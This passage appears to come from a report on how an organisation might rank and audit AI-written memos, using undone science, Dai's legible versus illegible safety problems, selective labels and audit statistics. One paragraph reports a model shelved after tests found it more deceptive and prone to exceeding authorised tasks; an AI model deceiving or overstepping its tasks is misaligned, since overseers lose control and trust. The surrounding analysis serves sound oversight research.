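
### Assumptions that everyone shares

A ranking by disagreement among critics tends to put a memo near the bottom if all the critics share an assumption that the memo relies on or denies. If the deliberating panel shares that assumption too, sending it more memos doesn't help, because its members are likely to agree with the critics.

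*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar case in Louisiana. Residents next to refineries and chemical plants suspected that the emissions were making them ill. They collected air in cheap devices called buckets, which take a sample over a few minutes and so can catch a flare or an accident. The state's limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year, and regulators took 24-hour samples every sixth day to get a broad picture. In 2001 campaigners reported that a bucket sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Officials rejected such claims because a sample taken over a few minutes can't show whether an average is over the limit.

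The officials had a point. If the limit applied to an eight-hour average, ten minutes at 29 times the limit in otherwise clean air would average only 60% of it. But residents also wanted to know whether short peaks cause illness, and comparing averages with a limit can't answer that. Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in the town of Norco in 2002, after residents had found very high concentrations of toxic chemicals there, but the programme didn't answer the question either because it too concentrated on long-term averages.

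People who test AI models could repeat this mistake. If authors, critics and panel members all judge a model by its average rate of misbehaviour, they may give the same answer to a memo arguing that rare bursts matter more.

### Importance that takes long study to see

Screeners will usually drop an argument whose importance takes five hours to see, either during the four-minute relevance test or the 20-minute ratings. This happens because the value-of-information criterion relies on their quick estimate of the stakes. Ranking by influence makes the problem worse, since people rarely quote a memo they haven't had time to understand.

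One entry on Dai's list concerns bargaining under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something mathematics already determines, such as a distant digit of π. Two AI systems might make a deal that depends on whether that digit is even. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* suggests that they could avoid the difficulty by calculating the digit, which might show that there was nothing to bargain over, but this would not work if the digit were too distant to calculate. After four minutes, a screener would probably see only a puzzle about π. It would take much longer to find out whether the puzzle affects agreements between rival AI systems, and it may turn out that it doesn't.

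Giving five hours to each of the month's 400 distinct arguments would take 2,000 hours, more than the panel has for all its deliberations. Screeners therefore have to rely on first impressions, and arguments with unfamiliar conclusions make bad first impressions. A podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought discusses how selecting against AI moral reasoning that looks "weird" to people could lock in something mediocre. Most strange conclusions are probably wrong, so a screener who rejects them quickly will usually be right, which makes the exceptions hard to notice.

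### Arguments nobody asked for

A ranking by any criterion can only order memos that exist, but screening for decision relevance does the most to keep memos from being written. If staff know that screeners look for it, they will ask the agents for memos about the board's agenda, and other topics may get none.

Sociologists call the equivalent in research "undone science". Frickel and colleagues use the term for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or other civil society groups think it could benefit many people. One of their four cases is a 1990s dispute about chlorine, centred on the Great Lakes. US and Canadian regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals individually and restricted those with proven harms. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises both governments, wanted to presume that the whole class of thousands was dangerous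 and phase out most uses of chlorine.

For most of a century, the industry had researched chlorine products and neglected alternatives, so a regulator looking for a substitute would have found fewer than might have existed. Even a Commission insider who opposed the phase-out thought society could live without chlorine, but described people as "captives of our past". Campaigners also argued that nobody could ever test so many substances one by one, and that calls for more testing therefore supported a system that could not work. Adding screeners has a similar limit, because they can't find a memo that no agent has written.

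People may also avoid asking for an argument because they expect trouble. Another case draws on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they considered off limits. Formal rules explained some of what they avoided, but more often they had learned an unwritten rule when someone attacked their own work or a colleague's. Some alcohol researchers, for example, wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but considered the subject taboo. Staff who saw a board react angrily to one memo might likewise stop asking the agents for similar ones, and the screening records would show nothing unusual.

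Frickel and colleagues acknowledge that their cases, three of them about health and the environment, can't show how common undone science is. People also disagree about what counts as undone. A topic one group considers neglected may seem worthless or dangerous to another, so a list of missing arguments would need scrutiny too.

### Legible and illegible problems

Dai's 2025 post describes a way in which choosing problems by what leaders understand could do harm. The argument has four premises:

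1. Some AI safety problems are legible, which means that company leaders and policymakers can see or understand them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while such a problem appears unsolved.
2. Other problems are illegible because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well allow deployment while these remain unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings deployment forward.
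4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely. Dai considers work on illegible problems much more valuable, if they are equally tractable, and argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai ranks this above trying to solve illegible problems directly, since a solution is unlikely to reach deployed systems if the people in charge don't understand what it is for.

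For example, suppose researchers will solve the last legible problem in six years and the last illegible one in eight. A laboratory that deploys once the legible problems are solved will run the system for two years with illegible problems unsolved. If extra researchers finish the legible problems in four years, the laboratory will deploy earlier and that period will grow to four years. If someone makes the illegible problems legible instead, the laboratory will wait eight years and deploy after all the problems are solved.

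Dai considers the risk that a model might help terrorists build biological weapons a legible problem. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because readers tend to dismiss a problem they can't understand. Dai's list includes the worry that human morality is often a product of status games, which amplify arbitrary parts of people's values with frightening results. It also includes the claim that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on their help with safety research. Dai reports that some of the listed problems have become more legible over the years, while others remain largely illegible to many important groups.

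The argument itself might have been one that nobody had written down. Dai was astonished to find no earlier statement of such a simple point after two or three decades of discussion about AI risk. A commenter replied that a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris already contained the core of it in other words, so even deciding whether an argument is missing can take some searching.

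### Replies to the distinction

Several commenters doubt the first premise, which one of them calls "the halt assumption". They point out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Others expect competition to push companies to deploy AI even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. Some legible problems also don't delay deployment. Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic prompted the post, and one commenter thinks that without Carlsmith, Anthropic's specification for its models' behaviour would be worse but dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

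Dai answers that the argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to hold up deployment". This preserves the logic but narrows the conclusion, which no longer counts against work on a specification that would never have delayed a release.

More recent evidence gives the halt assumption some support. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision shows that measured failings can stop a release at one company. It also fits Dai's third premise, because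 fixing those failings would remove OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model.

More legible problems may also be more important. One commenter suggests that the longer a problem has gone without a clear account of how it could cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is to be "terminally illegible" and harmless. Suppose an obscure problem has a 50% chance of being serious, and people who study a serious one have a 20% chance each year of finding such an account. After five years of failed attempts, the chance that the problem is serious falls to about 25%, and after ten years to about 10%. But only years of study lower the estimate, so if nobody has studied the problem, the chance is still 50%. Dai expects illegible problems to be neglected because researchers and funders often can't see them either. The commenter proposes recording how many hours people have spent on each problem,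 which would help separate hopeless problems from neglected ones.

The same commenter asks for an example of a problem that once seemed esoteric but later came with a clear account of how it could lead to catastrophe. Deceptive AI may be one, since Carlsmith describes how some ideas about it went from pure theory to testable claims. Such cases also support a different objection, that the best time to work on a problem may be once it is legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it and learn from experiments. Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, which may rarely be true.

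Finally, legibility is a matter of degree, as Dai accepts, and it depends on the audience. Some readers find it obvious that people could gradually lose power to AI systems that work as intended, while others think that solving alignment would remove the problem. Trying to solve a partly legible problem may be a good way to make it more legible. Work on legible problems can also help people solve less legible ones. For example, aligning today's models may build the knowledge and skills that people need to align much stronger ones, an argument Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

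A problem can be illegible for different reasons, and screeners would need to respond to each differently. One commenter lists four reasons: the problem affects only future systems, takes many steps to understand, conflicts with a mistaken view of current systems, or is emotionally or politically inconvenient. A longer briefing might help with a problem that takes many steps to understand, but it will do little for one that a board finds inconvenient.

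### Who assigns the stakes

A board member who doesn't see why a problem matters will tell screeners that no verdict on it would change their vote. The memo then fails the relevance test, even though the member might vote differently after understanding it. Screeners should therefore record whether the member understands the argument and would vote the same way even if it were true, or doesn't understand it. If the member doesn't understand it, screeners can explain the memo and ask again.

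Dai's argument suggests that giving no places to concerns the board doesn't recognise could be worse than wasting a few places. Suppose the board recognises 60 concerns about a model, misses 15 others, and will release the model once the panel has dealt with the 60, at one deliberation each. If all 20 monthly places go to recognised concerns, the board releases the model after three months with 15 concerns unexamined. If five places a month go to unrecognised concerns, release takes four months and the panel examines all 75. Those 15 would be hard to find among hundreds of obscure memos, many of which are obscure because their reasoning is confused.

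The ranking also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a memo argues that a voice-copying feature is safe to release, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, the laboratory expects to lose 5 units through lawsuits and lost customers, while the public would lose 100 to fraud. Perfect information about the memo is therefore worth 0.5 units to the laboratory and 10 to the public. If the last of the 20 places goes to a memo for which this value is 3, the panel examines the voice-copying memo only if the ranking counts the public's losses.

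A laboratory knows its own systems best and can act on a verdict immediately. Its estimates are probably most reliable for harms it would also suffer. One commenter on Dai's list argues that laboratory leaders would gladly accept a solution to the danger of AI killing or sidelining everyone, because that danger threatens them too. Another thinks companies will not understand what is unprofitable for them to understand, and mentions job losses as a harm the market rewards. Dai is unsure how far such conflicts come from mistakes that better arguments could correct, but thinks the people who build AI advisers may be easier to persuade than some company leaders.

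If a funder assigned the stakes, lost sales would probably matter less and the prospects of its own grants would matter more. Frickel and colleagues argue that elites set the agenda for public and private research funding, so research tends to reflect their assumptions and interests. They call this only a tendency, partly because funders differ. Several funders with different outlooks would therefore be a better check than one large funder, though all of them might miss a problem that most people would find hard to recognize.

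The affected public can notice harms that experts have not thought to measure, as the residents with buckets did. But people who are asked what matters may repeat the experts' priorities. Frickel and colleagues describe research at a British breast cancer charity, based on more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Very few of the women saw their involvement as a way to influence what the scientists studied, and some thought it would be inappropriate to try. A marginalised group of campaigners wanted scientists to study environmental causes of the disease, but these remained outside the mainstream. Dai also doubts that the average person is more likely than a laboratory leader to worry about the foundations of ethics. If the public estimated the stakes, the estimates would probably rise more for fraud and job losses than for the philosophical problems on Dai's list.

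Averaging these estimates would hide the disagreement. Screeners could record them separately and look more closely at any memo that one party ranks near the top and another near the bottom. The organisation would still have to decide how much weight to give each party's losses.

### The defence of a visible rule

Any method of selection would leave most memos unexamined. Without a rule, people would read whatever caught their eye or came from someone they knew, and they would probably neglect obscure arguments and unwelcome options at least as often as a ranking would. The researchers who avoided certain topics were mostly following unwritten rules. Frickel and colleagues are troubled that outside pressure could change what scientists studied, often without any public discussion.

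The Louisiana air standards were public, so residents could identify which evidence the standards excluded. Official procedures also helped campaigners answer the charge that the chemicals came from the buckets, because laboratories analysed bucket samples with the same federal method they used for official samples, and a US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory had checked the quality of the devices. But the standards also gave officials a ready-made reason to dismiss the results.

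A visible rule can also stay in place despite good criticism. Critics of chlorine pointed out that chemicals were being judged one at a time and proposed an alternative, but the industry and both governments resisted, and the International Joint Commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the phase-out in the mid-1990s. Publishing a selection rule is therefore most useful if someone outside the teams it affects can change it. The organisation could let anyone object that a criterion always excludes a certain kind of argument, and require that outside person to either revise the criterion or publish a reason for keeping it.

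## Estimating what the ranking misses

The panel gives verdicts only on the arguments that triage selects. Suppose screeners select 20 of a month's 500 memos, and the panel finds serious mistakes in ten of the 20. Those ten were clearly worth deliberating, but the other 480 memos might contain five serious mistakes or 200, and the organisation's records would look the same either way.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier choices

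Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. In one of their examples, a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that person on bail, so nobody can check whether the judge was right to detain the others.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans and had repayment data only for the applicants its loan officers had approved. Suppose the officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default, a rate of 10%. A proposed AI system would approve 500 of those 600, including 30 who defaulted, and 100 people the officers refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have repaid. The AI system's default rate could be anywhere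 from 5% (30 out of 600) to 22% (130 out of 600), so the company can't tell from its records whether the system would do better than the officers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution, called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two judges handle similar cases, and one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 70. An algorithm picks 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and researchers compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. Everyone in the comparison was released, so the researchers know their outcomes. An organisation could copy this by giving two screeners similar batches of memos and letting one select more than the other.

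If every screener rejects a memo, no one learns how it would have fared in group deliberation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume every case has some chance of selection. This assumption rarely holds when people find certain cases easy to rule out.

Training an AI screener on the panel's past verdicts could make the problem worse. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. The models had to predict who would then have a procedure to restore blood flow. Among tested patients, they ranked someone who had the procedure above someone who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients,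 they ranked someone who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days above someone who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two outcomes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a warning sign. Similarly, routine-looking memos might reach the panel only when a board member has a specific worry about them. If half of those memos are flawed, an AI screener trained on the verdicts would send the panel routine memos that nobody had reason to worry about.

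### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, partial verification bias, for longer. It arises when doctors confirm screening test results mainly for patients who tested positive. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented group of 500 people scanned for cancer.

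| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan's sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whose scans are abnormal. Among people who had a biopsy, this is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy. The correction assumes that people without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

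The corrected figure depends on very few biopsies. If two, instead of five, of the 40 people with normal scans had cancer, the sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its biopsies and examinations found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

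The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If people with normal scans had biopsies mainly because they had symptoms, they would be more likely to have cancer than others with normal scans, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. An organisation would have the same problem if the only low-ranked memos that reached the panel were ones someone had complained about.

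Checking only what a screen selects can make a poor screen look excellent. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used an AI model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it caught, so an analysis based on its labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, an error that labelling more adverts the same way would not have corrected.

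### Manuscripts that leading journals rejected

Researchers can sometimes find out what happened to rejected work because someone else accepted it. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of those rejected. The researchers compared how often the published manuscripts were cited.

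On average, the journals chose well. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those sent to reviewers, and manuscripts with lower reviewer scores also tended to receive fewer citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles (roughly the top 2%), 12 of them without review.

The journals' failure to accept any of the 14 most cited articles is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they had accepted only about 8% of the manuscripts that eventually appeared. If they had picked that many at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. But publication in a leading journal probably attracts citations, which should have helped the accepted articles into the top 14. The study therefore gives good evidence that the journals could tell weaker manuscripts from stronger ones, but no evidence that they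 could identify those that would be cited most.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of soundness. Researchers may cite an article only because it describes a method they use, and a careful study that settles a small question may get few citations. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), Bloom, an editor at the *BMJ*, replied that the journal's research editors choose work for qualities such as its potential effect on clinical practice, not for its likely citations. According to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the study's researchers acknowledge that some manuscripts may have suited specialist journals better.

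Average results can also hide a few serious misses. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked manuscripts rejected by the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Those that later appeared in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the articles the journal published. This gap suggests that the typical rejection was reasonable, but it is little help in judging how serious the worst mistake was.

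### A random audit in the invented case

A rejected paper can be sent to another journal, but a memo that the panel passes over cannot, so the organisation has to review some of these memos itself. Suppose two of the 20 monthly places go to random audits. The ranking fills the other 18 and passes over 482 memos a month, or 5,784 a year, and the organisation audits 24 of these, chosen at random. An argument counts as flawed only if it contains a mistake that would change a decision based on it. The same method could estimate how many sound arguments a board has wrongly ignored.

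Suppose the panel finds no flaw in any of the 24. If a share f of the passed-over arguments is flawed, the chance of drawing 24 sound ones is (1 − f)²⁴. The 95% upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

After a year of clean audits, the limit is therefore still about 12%, or 680 of the 5,784 arguments. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication approximate this limit as 3 divided by the number of patients, but only for more than 30 patients. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean audits, or more than twelve years at two a month.

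This assumes the panel never misses a flaw. If it catches only 70%, an audit of a random memo finds a flaw with probability 0.7 × f, and the limit rises to about 17%, or 970 arguments. Real reviewers may miss more. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right and the panel missed flaws at the clinicians' rate, the limit would be about 46%.

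The upper limit is a cautious bound but a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the results with what people already know. After 24 clean audits, someone who initially considered every share from 0% to 100% equally likely would expect about 4% of the arguments to be flawed. Another common starting assumption gives 2%. An organisation that planned for 12% might take too many hours away from the highest-ranked memos.

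Audits can also help estimate what share of all flawed arguments the ranking catches. Suppose the panel finds flaws in 108 of the year's 216 top-ranked memos. Each audited memo represents 241 of the memos the ranking passed over, which gives these estimates if the panel misses no flaws.

| Flaws found in 24 audits | Estimated flawed arguments passed over | 95% upper limit | Estimated share of flawed arguments that the ranking caught |
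|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 680 | 100% |
| 1 | 241 | 1,060 | 31% |
| 2 | 482 | 1,390 | 18% |

As with the biopsies, a single result changes the estimate greatly. At the upper limit for a clean year, the ranking would have caught only 14% of the flawed arguments. That would still be better than filling the 18 places at random, which would catch fewer than 4%.

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that human activity releases in cities, shows how an audit that finds no errors can mislead. Its team used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort 3,035 records of papers, and 2,343 rejections remained after a second pass. The team checked a random sample of 90 high-confidence rejections and found no relevant papers, so it let the rest of that group stand. It also checked 60 medium-confidence rejections. None of those papers was relevant either, but nine had looked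 promising enough to need closer reading. The team therefore went through all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 relevant papers. It would have missed them if it had considered only the number of relevant papers in the sample, so an organisation should record near misses as well as flaws.

The panel should not know which memos are audits, because members may read a memo less carefully if they know that screeners had a low opinion of it. Farahat found some evidence that this kind of knowledge affects judgement. A reader's judgements about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though the difference was not conclusive.

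### Rare and very harmful errors

Suppose that six of the year's 5,784 passed-over arguments, each in a different month, contain an error that could lead to an irreversible disaster. Each has a 2 in 482 chance of being audited, so there is only about a 2.5% chance that the audits include any of the six. The organisation would probably finish the year without learning about any of these errors.

Drawing more often from memos where a mistake would do the most harm can improve the odds. For example, 40 of the 482 memos might concern irreversible decisions. If one audit a month comes from these 40 and one from the other 442, each of the 40 has a 1 in 40 chance of being audited that month. If all six dangerous errors are in that group, the chance of drawing one rises to 15%.

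Simply counting flaws would now give the wrong overall estimate, because the draw favours one group. The organisation can correct this by dividing each flaw it finds by that memo's chance of selection, so that a flaw counts as 40 in the smaller group and 442 in the larger. If a year's audits find two flaws in the smaller group and one in the larger, the estimate is

2 × 40 + 1 × 442 = 522

flawed arguments, or 9%. The unweighted share, 3 out of 24, would suggest 12.5%.

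Reweighting works only if every memo has some chance of selection and the organisation records those chances before the draw. Taking both audits from the 40 high-stakes memos would raise the chance of finding one of the six errors to about 26%, but the organisation would learn nothing about the other 442. Even with one audit from each group, it learns less about the larger group, where 12 clean audits leave an upper limit of 22% on the error rate.

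A 14% chance of noticing a potential disaster is still poor protection. If a board is about to make an irreversible decision, the panel should directly examine the arguments that the decision depends on, regardless of their rank.

### What audits cost

Two audits take 120 person-hours a month, a tenth of the panel's time. They replace deliberations on the memos ranked 19th and 20th, which are probably worth less than those near the top. Suppose deliberation would gain 2.2 and 2 units on those memos, and 0.2 on average on a memo drawn by lot. The audits then reduce the total gain by 3.8 units a month, or about 46 a year. If they led to a better ranking that gained five extra units a month for three years, the improvement would add 180 units. A year of audits would therefore be worthwhile if it had slightly more than a one in four chance of leading to that improvement.

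The chance of finding a neglected kind of argument depends on how common it is among the arguments passed over. If it makes up 5% of them, 24 random draws have a 71% chance of including at least one example. But the organisation may need three examples to recognise a pattern, and the chance of drawing at least three is only 12%.

Audits sacrifice the least value when the ranking is poor, because the 19th memo is then hardly better than a random one. An organisation with a new ranking could reasonably begin with four or five audits a month and run fewer if the top-ranked memos prove much more valuable than the audited ones.

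Repeating the screening takes less work than deliberating. Primack, Regan and colleagues (2019) asked ten editors of the journal *Biological Conservation* to assess 40 manuscripts that it had already handled, without telling them which 20 it had sent out for review. New screeners could likewise re-mark some of the memos that were passed over. This would catch chance mistakes but not those that all screeners make.

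### Appeals, dissenters, lotteries and later reviews

Authors can often say exactly what a screener misread, so appeals may find more mistakes per hour than random draws. But an AI agent can appeal every rejection with almost no effort. The organisation could allow ten appeals a month, each backed by a member of staff, and have a new screener decide which memos should go to the panel. Appeals won't catch memos written to avoid the panel, because their authors have no reason to appeal. Appealed memos also aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are.

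A dissenter's place lets one panel member choose a memo each month without anyone else's agreement. This helps memos that one knowledgeable person considers vital but everyone else finds obscure, which would rank low on average marks. Similarly, four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can take up a case that the other five would turn away. The right to choose should rotate, or one member's interests could fill the place every month. The arrangement works best if the member has time to browse the rejected memos instead of choosing one that a colleague has recommended.

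Some research funders use partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants among proposals that met its criteria, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when it can't separate proposals near the cut-off. In the invented case, the top 12 memos could go straight to the panel, while those ranked 13th to 36th entered a draw for six places. Little would be lost if the screeners can't tell these 24 apart. The organisation could also test the ranking by checking whether memos ranked 13th to 24th proved more useful than those ranked 25th to 36th. Memos ranked below 36th would have no chance of selection, so a partial lottery can't replace random audits.

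When a decision goes wrong, the organisation can also look for a passed-over memo that would have prevented the mistake. This directs attention to errors that did harm, including rare ones that a small sample would probably miss. Hindsight can bias the review, though. A memo that correctly predicted a failed release looks good afterwards, but if 30 similar memos had warned against releases that went well, screeners may have been right to rank it low. Reviewers should therefore read it alongside memos about successful decisions, without knowing which decision failed.

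Selective labels affect these reviews too. A bad project that a funder supports may fail visibly, but a good project it rejects leaves no failure to investigate, just as a refused loan can't default. The reviews also come too late to help with irreversible decisions.

These methods are better than audits at finding particular omissions, but estimating how many remain requires a random draw with known selection probabilities. With two places to spare, an organisation could use one for an audit and let appeals and dissenters compete for the other. If the audits found no omissions in a year, the upper limit on the omission rate would then be 22%, compared with 12% if both places were used for audits. That loss of precision seems acceptable if the other place regularly produces useful verdicts.

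### Omissions that no audit can find

An audit can draw only from a list of existing memos, so it can't find an argument that no agent has written or a memo that someone removed before the draw. The list should therefore include memos that screeners merged as duplicates, left on the waiting list or withheld for security reasons.

If panel members share a false assumption with the critics, they will approve an audited memo that relies on it, and the organisation will count their approval as evidence that the ranking works. Three hundred clean audits would bring the calculated limit down to 1% even if all 300 memos contained that mistake. Sending some audited memos to a second panel with a different background could expose the mistake, but only if the second panel doesn't share the assumption.

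An audit of single memos will miss errors that arise only when a safety assessment combines them, such as counting results as independent when they rely on the same theory. The organisation can add the assessment to the list if someone has written it down.
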